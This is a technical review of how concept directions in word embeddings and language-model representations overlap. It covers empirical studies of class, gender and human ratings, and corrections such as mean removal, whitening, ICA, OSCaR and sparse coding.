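In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) give an early argument for overlap. They count automatic generalisation among the main advantages of representations that spread each item over many units. Giving related items perpendicular representations would remove that advantage.

To see why, suppose a one-layer network computes $w^\top x$ for an item with vector $x$, and its weights $w$ start at zero. We teach it a fact about wolves by training it to output 1 for the wolf's unit vector $x_1$. Each training step adds a multiple of $x_1$ to the weights, so training ends at $w = x_1$. For the dog's unit vector $x_2$, the network now outputs $x_1^\top x_2$, which is the cosine between the two vectors. If the cosine is 0.7, the network outputs 0.7 for dogs without any training on them, so the fact partly generalizes. It doesn't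 generalize if the vectors are perpendicular, because the output is then 0.

If the fact is true only of wolves, the same calculation describes an unwanted transfer to other concepts. Whether overlap helps therefore depends on whether it reflects real similarity between concepts, and checking this requires evidence from trained embeddings.

### Class and gender in a century of books

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, measured angles between concept directions in books published in the United States. They trained a separate 300-dimensional embedding for each decade of the twentieth century using word2vec, which learns vectors by predicting words from their neighbours. They built directions for gender, morality and five aspects of social class (affluence, education, cultivation, status, and employment as owner versus worker), each averaged over up to 42 word pairs.

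The method was first tested on modern text against a survey in which Americans rated 59 items, such as steak, golf and opera, by class, gender and race. The items' scores in a GloVe embedding correlated with these ratings at 0.90 for gender, 0.57 for class and 0.44 for race, so conclusions about gender are better supported than those about race.

Many of the overlaps in the historical embeddings are small. In one example, the employment and cultivation directions are 90 degrees apart, and the status direction is 79.3 degrees from employment and 85.5 degrees from cultivation. The cosines are 0, 0.19 and 0.08. The squares of the last two add up to about 0.04, so employment and cultivation together account for only about 4 per cent of the squared length of the status direction.

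A cosine of 0.08 is also well within the range of chance in 300 dimensions. The study's 2018 preprint compares gender with 442 pairs of common antonyms in American books from 1890 to 1910, and some of the cosines are larger. The closest pair was rugged–delicate, with a cosine of 0.22, followed by soft–loud, tender–tough and timid–bold, all with absolute cosines of at least 0.18. We would expect fewer than one of 442 random directions in 300 dimensions to reach 0.18.

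That expectation assumes the directions spread over all 300 dimensions, which may not be true. A comparison with British books of the same period is better evidence. Four of the five antonym pairs closest to gender in the American embedding were also among the five closest in the British one. Chance overlaps would be very unlikely to recur like this in an embedding trained separately on different books.

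Changes over time also suggest that some correlations reflect meaning. At the start of the century, the education direction overlapped only weakly with affluence, but by the end it overlapped with affluence more than any other direction did. Most other angles between directions hardly changed. All the embeddings had 300 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions can't easily explain why this angle changed so much more than most others.

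A possible explanation comes from census records, in which the correlation between an occupation's average income and its average years of education rose sharply between 1950 and 2000. The correlation between the affluence and education scores of occupation names rose over the same period. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans also used regression to measure how words' education scores relate to their affluence scores when cultivation scores are held fixed. The relationship was slightly negative in the first half of the twentieth century and strongly positive by the 1990s.

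Throughout the century, general books associated affluence with femininity, although men earned and owned more. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans suggest that writers treated women's clothes and jewellery as displays of family wealth. In embeddings trained on sociology journals, affluence leaned towards masculinity in the second half of the century, when the discipline was paying more attention to unequal pay. The journals provide far less text than the books, so the angles measured from them are noisier, but the reversal makes sense if the correlation follows what authors write, which can differ from what men and women actually earn.

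### Human ratings and language models

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline used 28 scales to test how much of the overall pattern in large language models' token embeddings matches human judgement, which a few angles can't show. Token embeddings are the tables that convert each token into a vector before a model does any further processing, so they resemble ordinary word embeddings. The main results are for Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

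The human data came from a recent semantic differential survey of 1,750 Americans, averaging 24 ratings per word on each scale. The researchers kept the 301 words that the models store as single tokens. They dropped 12 of the 40 scales, some because they nearly duplicated others (human–machine, for example, resembles natural–artificial), so the remaining correlations are more informative.

Across the 28 scales, the embedding scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7. Each of the 378 pairs of scales also has one correlation in the survey and another in the embedding. In the 12-billion-parameter model, these two sets of numbers correlated at 0.82 when the scores came from the survey's words, and at 0.73 when they came from the whole vocabulary.

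The cosines between the directions themselves correlated at 0.76 with the survey correlations. Many cosines were below 0.05, but a large share were between 0.1 and 0.3. In an embedding with more than 1,000 dimensions, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of at most about 0.03, so a cosine of 0.1 would rarely occur by chance.

The first three principal components of the embedding scores held between 40 and 55 per cent of the variance, compared with 10.7 per cent for three components of 28 uncorrelated scales. The eigenvalue argument behind Welch's bound turns this share into a minimum for the correlations. If three components hold a share $s$ of the variance of $k$ scales with equal variance, the mean squared correlation between scales is at least

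$$\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\left(\frac{s^2k^2}{3} + \frac{(1-s)^2k^2}{k-3} - k\right).$$

With $k = 28$, the root-mean-square correlation must be at least 0.18 for a share of 40 per cent and at least 0.28 for 55 per cent.

The components only partly match Osgood's. The first is clearly evaluation and the third is roughly activity, but the second runs from blank and bland to colourful and savoury, which is closer to vividness than to potency.

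The 0.82 is strong evidence that the embedding reproduces the human pattern, but it can't show whether individual correlations have the right size. If every correlation in the embedding were exactly twice the human one, the two sets would still correlate perfectly. Squaring 0.82 gives 0.67, so about a third of the variation in the embedding's correlations has no linear relation to the human ones. Some of that is noise, but some could come from spurious correlations. (The embedding's correlations were generally lower than those in the survey, though noisy scores would produce that too.)

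### Moving a word along one direction

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline also tested whether overlap between directions affects a model's answers. They moved a word's vector along one direction by 35 per cent of the vector's length, restored its original length, and prompted the model to choose between two antonyms from a different scale. For instance, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" and measured whether the model became more likely to choose "kind" over "cruel" to describe it. They averaged the probabilities over ten antonym pairs per scale and both orders of presentation.

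The interference formula predicts the size of this side effect. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.3, the score on the second scale moves 30 per cent as much as the score on the first, before the vector's length is restored.

As predicted, side effects on the answers were larger for pairs of directions with larger cosines. In the smallest model, they averaged about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The experiment can't show that these side effects are appropriate, because an overlap that came from chance packing would produce them too.

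### The same pattern inside the models

Language models transform token vectors layer by layer, which could separate the concepts. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) looked for the overlaps in hidden states, the vectors a model computes in its intermediate layers. They used two Llama models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters, and got similar results with two Qwen models.

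For each of 360 words, they gave the model four short prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the hidden states over the tokens and prompts. They built each of 32 directions by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. Scores on these directions correlated with human ratings at between 0.3 and just over 0.8, and the cosines between directions again predicted the correlations between scales in the survey.

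The components analysis was run on the word scores and, separately, on the directions themselves. The second analysis is a stricter test because it doesn't depend on which words are in the sample.

| Data | Share held by the first three components | Share if uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, 20 scales | over 70% | 15% |
| Token-embedding scores, 28 scales | 40–55% | 10.7% |
| Hidden-state scores, 32 scales | over 70% | 9.4% |
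| Hidden-state directions, 3B model | over 45% | 9.4% |
| Hidden-state directions, 70B model | over 33% | 9.4% |

The hidden-state scores can be much more strongly correlated than the directions because the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ affects correlations but not cosines. Still, if the raw directions have equal lengths, a share of 33 per cent requires a root-mean-square cosine of at least about 0.15, compared with about 0.01 for random directions in the 70B model's 8,192 dimensions.

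Moving words along the directions produced side effects here too, in proportion to the cosines. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much weaker in the 70B model, which suggests that the larger model is less sensitive to this kind of intervention in general, not that its concepts are more independent.

The kinds of rating scales psychologists use are strongly correlated, so three components capture most of their variance, but these scales don't capture most of what an embedding encodes. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans found that 20 rating scales reduced well to three components in a word2vec embedding, even with scores for 50,000 words. In the full 300-dimensional vectors of the same words, the first component held only 3.4 per cent of the variance.

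### A test for one pair of concepts

Even if correlations between embedding scores agree with those between human ratings across hundreds of concept pairs, the correlation for a single pair, such as size and danger, may still be spurious. For one pair, we can compare the correlation $r$ between the two sets of embedding scores with the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of human ratings, using the same words for both and excluding the words that define the directions. If each direction tracks its own concept, the excess, $r - \rho$, is the part of the correlation that may be spurious.

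A simple model of leakage shows what the excess measures. Let $h_a$ and $h_b$ be the ratings, scaled to variance one, and suppose that each score picks up a fraction $\lambda$ of the other concept, so that $s_a = h_a + \lambda h_b$ and $s_b = h_b + \lambda h_a$. The correlation between the scores is then

$$r = \frac{\rho(1+\lambda^2) + 2\lambda}{1 + \lambda^2 + 2\lambda\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, this gives $r = 0.8$, an excess of 0.2. The same leak between unrelated concepts ($\rho = 0$) gives $r = 0.38$, so the excess understates leakage between concepts that are already related. Regressing the size scores on both sets of ratings avoids this problem because the coefficient for danger estimates $\lambda$ directly.

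Noise lowers the correlation between two sets of scores, so it can hide a spurious correlation. Suppose the scores correlate with their own ratings at $v_a$ and $v_b$, and the rest of their variation is random error. The expected correlation between the scores is $v_a v_b \rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the ratings. For animals in GloVe, Grand and colleagues found $v = 0.67$ for size and 0.60 for danger. If people's ratings of the two correlated at 0.6, the scores should correlate at about 0.24. An embedding correlation of 0.6 would equal the correlation between the ratings, but most of it would come from something the two sets of scores share beyond the ratings.

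In the language-model results, if a typical score correlates with its human ratings at 0.5, random errors would shrink the correlations between human ratings to a quarter of their size, so a typical correlation of 0.4 would become 0.1. The components analysis of the token embeddings implies a typical correlation of at least 0.18. This rough calculation suggests that the errors on different scales are correlated, perhaps because a general sense of good or bad enters all the scores. The embedding could then have the right pattern of correlations, but with larger values than the accuracy of its scores would predict.

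Such an excess may be spurious, but it could also reflect usage that the ratings don't capture. For example, writers may describe large animals as dangerous more often in stories than people do in surveys. Checking this requires going back to the text, for instance to compare how often words for large and small animals appear near words about danger.

The human correlation can also be too high. Someone who likes puppies may rate them as kind, beautiful and successful without considering each scale separately, which would raise $\rho$ and hide an excess in the embedding. Sampling error is also larger when there are fewer words. With 34 animals, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.33 to 0.78, compared with about 0.52 to 0.67 for 301 words. Resampling the words and recomputing $r - \rho$ each time gives a confidence interval for the excess.

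Finally, raters and corpora can share a bias. Music historians trace techno to African American artists in Detroit in the 1980s, but Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans found that both the embedding and their survey respondents placed it towards the white end of the race scale. The test would not flag this association as spurious, and by definition it isn't, because it exists in both usage and judgement. Studying the history of techno rather than its reputation requires evidence from outside the corpus and the survey, like the census data used for education and income.

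## Overlap from a shared mean, word frequency and word choice, and the linear corrections for it

Concept scores can correlate more strongly than human ratings do even when the embedding has enough dimensions for every feature. This can happen because all word vectors share a common component, a few directions hold far more variance than the rest, and the word pairs that define a concept usually differ in other ways too. Several linear transformations might remove the resulting overlap, but some leave the angles between concept directions unchanged, and others also remove associations that people make.

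### The vector that all words share

*All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) found that word vectors have a mean well away from zero, whereas vectors pointing equally in all directions would average to nearly zero. In a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding, the mean vector has a length of 3.15, and the word vectors have an average length of 8.30. The average dot product between two word vectors equals the squared length of the mean, about 9.9, so two unrelated words typically have a cosine of roughly $9.9/8.3^2 \approx 0.14$.

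The mean vector is even longer relative to the word vectors (1.25 against 2.32) in an embedding trained with skip-gram, a version of word2vec. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, traced this to the training method. Skip-gram pulls a word's vector towards the vectors of its real neighbours and pushes it away from the vectors of randomly drawn words, called "negative samples". Early in training every dot product is near zero, so each push is as strong as each pull, and with five random words per real neighbour the pushes outweigh the pulls. The word vectors end up in a narrow cone, with the neighbour vectors pointing the opposite way. Adding more random words made the word vectors align more closely with their mean, so the cone is largely a by-product of a training setting. GloVe has no negative samples, and its neighbour vectors are roughly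 noisy copies of its word vectors, so adding the two together makes sense.

The common vector $\mu$ has little effect on concept directions. It cancels when word vectors are subtracted to form a direction, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ already measures variation around the mean, so subtracting $\mu$ from every word changes neither the cosine between two concept directions nor the correlation between dot-product scores.

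It does matter if we score words by cosine. For a direction $a$ of length one, the score of a word is

$$\frac{a^\top v}{|v|} = \frac{a^\top \mu + a^\top (v-\mu)}{|v|} .$$

Suppose $a^\top\mu$ and $b^\top\mu$ are both 1. The mean then adds 0.2 to both scores of a word whose vector has length 5, but only 0.1 to both scores of one whose vector has length 10. This makes the two sets of scores rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to either concept, which subtracting the mean first prevents.

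### Word frequency and the widest directions

Mu and Viswanath found that, even after subtracting the mean from word vectors, about ten of the 300 principal components have much more variance than the others, and the first two visibly vary with word frequency. Mimno and Thompson found a similar pattern in a smaller GloVe embedding, where frequent words clustered together and pointed away from rarer ones. In skip-gram, frequency made little difference to how closely a word aligned with the mean.

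A wide frequency direction can make scores correlate even if the concept directions barely overlap. Suppose the positive words for size and for danger are both slightly commoner than their opposites, so that each direction has a component of 0.2 along the frequency direction and the two are otherwise perpendicular. Their cosine is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, well within the range of chance. Now let the variance along the frequency direction be ten times that of any other direction. (This is a realistic ratio, close to that of the widest component in the word2vec embedding of Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans.) The correlation between the scores is

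$$\frac{10 \times 0.04}{0.96 + 10 \times 0.04} \approx 0.29 .$$

An analyst who checks only the cosine would miss this. A simple test is to recompute the correlation between the scores with log frequency held constant.

Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, give some reason to doubt that frequency is so easy to isolate. They trained a single direction each for sentiment, concreteness and frequency in word2vec vectors. The sentiment and concreteness directions put about 81 per cent of test pairs in the right order, but the frequency direction ordered only 68 per cent correctly. They suggest that rare words can appear in the same contexts as common ones, so a word's contexts are a poor guide to its frequency. However, all their frequency test words came from the 5,000 most common, which probably made the task harder, because a direction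 can separate very common words from rare ones and still be poor at ordering words within that range.

Not every effect of frequency is spurious. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) ranked words by frequency alone as a baseline. This ranking agreed with human ratings on the order of 65 per cent of word pairs for complexity and 63 per cent for formality, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Rare words often are more complex and more formal, so a correlation between complexity and formality scores may arise from frequency and still match human judgement.

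### Poorly matched word pairs

Erk and Apidianaki mainly wanted to improve directions built from a few "seed" words, such as the three safe and three dangerous words that Grand and colleagues used for danger. They reused Grand and colleagues' ratings and GloVe vectors. On average, the seed directions ordered 64 per cent of pairs correctly, and for some combinations they did no better than guessing.

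They then fitted new directions to the human ratings of some of the words and tested them on the rest. Directions fitted to the ratings alone scored only 54 per cent. With 300 coordinates and at most about 50 rated words, many directions fit perfectly, and the method could fit even shuffled ratings without error. The average score rose to 80 per cent when they kept the new direction close to the seed direction and also gave the seed words extreme ratings.

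| Category and feature | Seed words only | Seed words and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| US states by cost | 46% | 83% |
| Animals by intelligence | 48% | 79% |
| Clothing by wealth | 62% | 82% |
| Animals by danger | 70% | 84% |
| First names by gender | 87% | 87% |

The gains were largest where the seed words had failed, which suggests that the embedding contains information, for example about the intelligence of animals, that the seed words didn't capture. But a more accurate direction can still reflect other properties. If costly states are also wealthy, a direction fitted to cost ratings can predict those ratings partly from wealth. Erk and Apidianaki fitted one property at a time and didn't measure the overlap between the new directions.

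Without ratings, we can at least check whether the seed pairs agree with each other. Cultural Cartography's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a guide to a text-analysis package, demonstrates a measure by Boutyline and Johnston called PairDir, which shows how parallel the difference vectors are. For eight pairs defining a soft–hard direction in word2vec, the average was only 0.17. The pair soft–hard itself scored 0.30, while delicate–dense scored almost exactly zero and so contributed nothing but noise. (*A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) proposes another reliability measure for such lists.)

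We can estimate what an agreement of 0.17 means for the final direction. Suppose each difference has length one, any two of them have cosine $c$, and their remaining parts are perpendicular to each other. The average of $n$ differences then has a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/n}}$$

with the direction they have in common. For $c = 0.17$, this is 0.41 with one pair, 0.62 with three and 0.79 with eight. Even with eight pairs, more than a third of the direction's squared length has nothing to do with the concept.

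If the rest is random, it adds only the small overlaps expected by chance. A second property that differs in the same way across all the pairs is a greater risk, because averaging can't remove it. "Safe", "harmless" and "calm" are all more pleasant than "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening", so the danger direction will contain some of the good–bad direction and will overlap with any other scale whose ends differ in pleasantness. This shared difference also makes the pairs look more parallel, which raises PairDir.

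### Why rotating the axes doesn't help

Since the coordinates of an embedding have no fixed meaning, it is tempting to look for a rotation that lines them up with concepts. But a rotation $Q$ leaves dot products between concept directions unchanged, just as it does for word vectors, so $(Qa)^\top (Qb) = a^\top b$ and every angle stays the same. It also turns $\Sigma$ into $Q\Sigma Q^\top$, which gives

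$$(Qa)^\top (Q\Sigma Q^\top)(Qb) = a^\top \Sigma\, b ,$$

so every correlation between scores stays the same too.

The method of Rothe and colleagues has this limit. It learns a rotation that moves sentiment to coordinate 1, concreteness to coordinate 11 and frequency to coordinate 21. Coordinate axes are perpendicular, so this can work perfectly only if the best directions for the three properties were already perpendicular. The researchers say they assume the three properties don't correlate, and that this assumption might be wrong for other properties.

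To change the angles, a transformation has to stretch the space. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that any claim based on cosines assumes an inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors, and that the usual dot product is only one choice. A correction that stretches the space is equivalent to choosing a different inner product, so it needs its own justification.

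### Removing the mean and the top components

Mu and Viswanath propose the simplest correction. Subtract the mean from every word vector, find the principal components $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of the result, and delete each word's component along the first $D$ of them:

$$v' = (v - \mu) - \sum_{i=1}^{D} \bigl(u_i^\top (v-\mu)\bigr)\, u_i .$$

"All-but-the-Top" recommends removing the top $D$ principal components, with $D$ about one hundredth of the number of dimensions, and uses $D = 2$ for GloVe. Data analysts usually do the opposite, keeping the components with the most variance and discarding those with the least as noise.

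The corrected GloVe vectors agreed better with human judgements on most tests. The correlation on SimLex-999 rose from 0.41 to 0.45, and the average score for judging the similarity of sentences rose from 49.2 to 56.8. The score fell on one of the seven word-similarity tests, from 0.77 to 0.74. Accuracy on analogies barely changed, from 76.9 to 77.2 per cent. Analogies, like concept directions, depend on differences between word vectors, and Mu and Viswanath suggest that the subtraction had already cancelled the mean and part of the top components.

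For concept scores, then, most of the benefit should come from deleting the components. In the frequency example above, removing the frequency direction would reduce the correlation from 0.29 to zero. All overlap outside the deleted components remains, including overlap from ambiguous words and from packing many features into few dimensions. The method also deletes any meaning along the top components, so if complex words really are rarer, a complexity direction loses part of its signal.

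### Whitening

Whitening treats all directions alike. It computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ over the vocabulary and multiplies each centred word vector by $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, which shrinks the wide directions and stretches the narrow ones until all have variance one. If we rebuild the concept directions from the whitened words, $a$ becomes $Wa$ and $b$ becomes $Wb$. Then

$$\text{Cov}(Wv) = W \Sigma W = I$$
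$$\text{corr}(Wa, Wb) = \frac{(Wa)^\top I\, (Wb)}{|Wa|\,|Wb|} = \cos(Wa, Wb) .$$

After whitening, there is only one number to report for each pair of concepts. It is also free of the ambiguity that Carrington and colleagues found in GloVe's objective. The new dot product between the directions is $a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b$, and if someone had first stretched the embedding with an invertible matrix $C$, the result would be

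$$(Ca)^\top (C \Sigma C^\top)^{-1} (Cb) = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b ,$$

the same as before.

Whitening can also remove spurious overlap completely in one ideal case. Suppose there are exactly as many features as dimensions, the features are uncorrelated with variance one, and the columns of $D$ are their directions, at any angles to each other. Then $\Sigma = DD^\top$, and the dot products between the whitened directions are the entries of

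$$D^\top (DD^\top)^{-1} D = I .$$

All the directions are now perpendicular. But when there are more features than dimensions, $D$ has no inverse, so the last step fails and the overlap that Welch's bound requires remains.

If the features really are correlated, with correlation matrix $R$, the same calculation gives $R^{-1}$ instead of $I$. For two features with correlation $\rho$, the cosine between their whitened directions is $-\rho$, so whitening reverses the sign of a real association rather than setting it to zero.

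This happens with the four words used earlier to compare cosine and correlation. They lie at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and their scores on the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) correlate at 0.6. Whitening halves the first coordinate, which turns the directions into (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). The words' new scores are 1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5 on the first direction and −0.5, 1.5, −1.5, 0.5 on the second, and these correlate at −0.6.

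What the scores measure has changed. If the features are size and danger, the whitened size score is proportional to $z_1 - \rho z_2$, which is how large an animal is compared with what its danger would lead us to expect. A manatee scores very high and a tiger lower than its size deserves. The correlation of this score with size itself is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, or 0.8 when $\rho = 0.6$. (As Yao and colleagues explain, a difference between words and a readout vector transform differently. If we adjust $a$ and $b$ as readouts, so that every word keeps its old score, the correlation stays at +0.6.)

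This derivation assumes seed pairs that differ in only one feature, but a loss of about that size does occur in practice. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the token embeddings of language models, the average correlation between concept scores and human ratings fell by about 20 per cent. They argue that people draw on the shared variance when they judge words, for instance by letting a general sense of good and bad influence many scales, so removing it makes the scores less like human judgements. Whitening may also make every score noisier, because it stretches the narrowest directions the most and these may contain mainly noise. The 20 per cent drop doesn't show how much each effect contributes, and it may be different for GloVe.

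### The causal inner product and its critics

The best-known argument for whitening comes from work on language models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) starts from a language model's last step, which takes the dot product of a context vector with each token's output vector and converts the results into probabilities. As in GloVe, only the dot products between the two sets of vectors matter, and these do not fix the angles within either set.

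They resolve this by deciding which concepts should have perpendicular directions. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as with male–female and English–French. A causal inner product makes the directions of all causally separable concepts perpendicular. Their practical version is $a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b$, with $\Sigma$ computed from the output vectors of the vocabulary, which is the same as taking the dot product after whitening. An advantage of this product is that it links the direction that measures a concept to the direction that changes it in the model's output. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the product to pairs of concepts. It treats values near zero as a sign that the concepts are separable, and structured deviations from zero as a sign that some association remains.

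In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to categories. Their theory predicts, for example, that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They reported this pattern in Google's Gemma model.

Two critiques, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and the longer *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the same pattern appears almost everywhere after whitening. Using the original code, the critics replaced the animals with emotions, and then with nonsense categories of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Both replacements looked just as perpendicular. Words for joy were centred near zero on a "sadness" axis, though one might expect opposites to have negative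 values. The longer critique found the same geometry in random, untrained output vectors.

The critics give two reasons. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, in which random directions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a standard deviation of 0.022 for the cosine. Whitening also spreads the tokens' vectors apart. In the extreme case of as many dimensions as tokens, it can make all of them perpendicular, and then any invented hierarchy passes the test. Take three perpendicular vectors $p$, $q$ and $r$ of length one, call their average $g = (p+q+r)/3$ the vector of a category, and treat $p$ as a subcategory. Then

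$$g^\top (p - g) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0 ,$$

whatever the three tokens mean.

Park replied that the joy–sadness plot didn't include an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22. That is about ten standard deviations from chance, so whitening had not made the two vectors perpendicular. A positive cosine is plausible even for opposites, because joy and sadness are both emotions and writers use the words in similar contexts.

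He accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines and added several. With randomly chosen parent categories, the cosines were not zero, so high dimensionality alone didn't explain the result. With shuffled vectors, which amount to random categories nested in the same way, the directions were perpendicular, as in the calculation above. He then estimated the parent and child vectors from sets of words that no longer overlapped. The directions were still perpendicular for the real categories but not for the shuffled ones.

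This last test is good evidence that semantic hierarchies have some real structure in the whitened space. It doesn't support the simpler inference that two concepts are independent because their whitened cosine is near zero, since most random pairs would also have a near-zero cosine. A more persuasive result would be a cosine closer to zero than that of comparable shuffled concepts, or one that is large before whitening and near zero afterwards.

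Language models may also need less correction than the theory implies. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that the training objective doesn't determine the ordinary dot product, but gradient descent tends towards solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular under it.

### Independent component analysis

Whitening does not determine the axes, because a whitened embedding stays white under any rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) can then be used to look for axes that each have a meaning. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, whitened several kinds of word embedding and then rotated them to make the coordinates as statistically independent as possible.

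ICA searches for the rotation whose coordinates are furthest from normally distributed, because mixing independent properties produces a distribution closer to normal. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution, measures how much of a variable's variation comes from a few extreme values. A property such as "to do with cars" is near zero for most words and large for a few, so its excess kurtosis is high. If two independent properties both have excess kurtosis $\kappa$, their equal mixture $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ has excess kurtosis $\kappa/2$.

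In a 300-dimensional skip-gram embedding, many of the resulting axes are easy to name. "Ferrari" scores high on an axis of car words and another of Italian words, and "Kurosawa" on axes for film and Japan. To test this more systematically, Yamagiwa and colleagues added an unrelated word to the top five words of each axis and divided its distance from them by their distances from each other. A ratio of 1 means the unrelated word doesn't stand out. The average ratio was 1.57 for ICA, 1.26 for varimax, an older rotation method, and 1.13 for whitened principal components.

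ICA also works on stretched embeddings, as expected from the invariance of whitening. Matching words across languages by their ICA coordinates gave the correct translation 43 per cent of the time, both before and after the embeddings were randomly stretched and rotated. Accuracy fell from 78 to 20 per cent for a supervised method that can only rotate the embeddings.

However, the second step of ICA is a rotation, which preserves angles, so the size and danger directions have exactly the same cosine after ICA as after whitening alone. ICA provides a new set of axes, and size need not be one of them. It also can't find more axes than the embedding has dimensions, so it can't give each of 2,000 features its own axis.

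The "independent" components are not fully independent either. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the remaining dependence by averaging the product $S_i^2 S_j^2$ over all words, where $S_i$ and $S_j$ are a word's scores on two axes. For independent axes with variance one, the average is 1. It was 0.99 for an axis of food dishes paired with an axis of statesmen and philosophers, but 1.93 for dishes and beer. For DNA and acids it was 2.32, largely because words such as "ribose" score high on both.

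Axes that are more dependent on each other tend to be closer in meaning. Oyama and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4o mini, which of two axes was more closely related to a given one. It chose the most dependent partner 69 per cent of the time and an axis with little dependence 27 per cent of the time. For the fifth most dependent partner, the split was 56.5 to 40.5 per cent. The study covers only skip-gram vectors, and human judges might have answered differently. After whitening, ordinary correlation is zero for every one of these pairs, so it cannot show that the axis for dishes is more related to the one for beer than to the one for statesmen.

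### Making two chosen directions perpendicular

All these methods transform the whole embedding without using information about which concepts matter. One can instead pick two concepts and correct only the plane that contains their directions. Suppose these directions, $a$ and $b$, have length one and a cosine of 0.4, and a word's component in the plane is $\alpha a + \beta b$. The word's score on $a$ is then $\alpha + 0.4\beta$, which includes a contribution from the second concept. A linear map that keeps $a$ fixed and moves $b$ to a perpendicular direction removes this contribution, so the score becomes $\alpha$.

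Dev and colleagues (2021) proposed a method of this kind, OSCaR, to reduce bias in embeddings, for example by separating gender from occupation. Older methods delete the gender direction, which also removes harmless information, such as the fact that "grandmother" is a feminine word. OSCaR keeps both concepts and rotates words within the plane. A word along $a$ doesn't move, a word along $b$ turns by the full angle needed to make the directions perpendicular, and words between them turn by intermediate angles. The rotation preserves each vector's length and its components outside the plane.

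OSCaR isn't strictly linear because it rotates different words by different amounts. If we rebuild the two directions from the moved seed words, they may not be exactly perpendicular. Aboagye and colleagues (2023) introduce iterative subspace rectification, which recomputes the directions and repeats the correction until they are perpendicular. It also extends to more than two concepts. Once the directions are perpendicular, an ordinary rotation can place each on its own coordinate.

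Perpendicular directions can still give correlated scores, which can be an advantage here. In the linear version, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ correlate at 0.6 across words because large animals are more dangerous, the corrected scores still correlate at 0.6, and the correction removes only the leak. This requires seed pairs that each capture a single concept. If the danger words also describe larger things, the overlap of 0.4 partly reflects meaning, and the correction removes that part too. As a side effect, it also changes the angles between size or danger and other concepts with components in the plane, such as strength.

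## How a dense embedding is turned into a sparse one

Whitening and rotation keep a GloVe embedding at 300 numbers, but sparse methods give each word a longer list, often 1,000 to 3,000 numbers, and force most of them to be zero. Researchers hope that each non-zero number then measures only one feature.

### The objective

Sparse methods use the equation of the superposition model, $x = Dz$, and estimate both $D$ and $z$ from the word vectors alone. The estimated $D$ is the dictionary, its columns are the atoms, and the estimated $z$ for a word is its sparse code.

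A common approach is to minimise

$$\sum_{w=1}^{V} \Bigl( \lVert x_w - D z_w \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z_w \rVert_1 \Bigr)$$

over the dictionary and all the codes, with non-negative weights and atoms of length one. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, used this version on the token embeddings of language models. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between a word's vector and the vector rebuilt from its code. The second is the ℓ1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights multiplied by a constant $\lambda$.

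The penalty uses the sum of the weights because counting them would make the problem too hard. Finding the best five of 2,000 atoms for one word by trial would mean comparing about 265 trillion combinations. The sum is easy to minimise for a fixed dictionary, and it still makes many weights exactly zero. With a single atom $d$, the best weight is

$$z = \max\bigl(0,\; d^\top x - \lambda/2\bigr) .$$

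If $\lambda = 0.4$, an atom whose dot product with the word is 0.15 gets a weight of zero, as intended. An atom with a dot product of 1 gets a weight of 0.8, which is too small. This side effect is called shrinkage.

The alternative is to drop the penalty and allow at most $k$ non-zero weights per word. This limit doesn't shrink the weights, but it is the same for every word, however many senses the word has.

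### What goes wrong at the extremes

The length of the atoms must be restricted because rescaling could otherwise reduce the ℓ1 penalty. Doubling every atom and halving every weight halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, and this can be repeated indefinitely. *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling* (2016) limits the length of each atom to one. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) instead adds a small penalty on the atoms, tuned to keep their lengths close to one.

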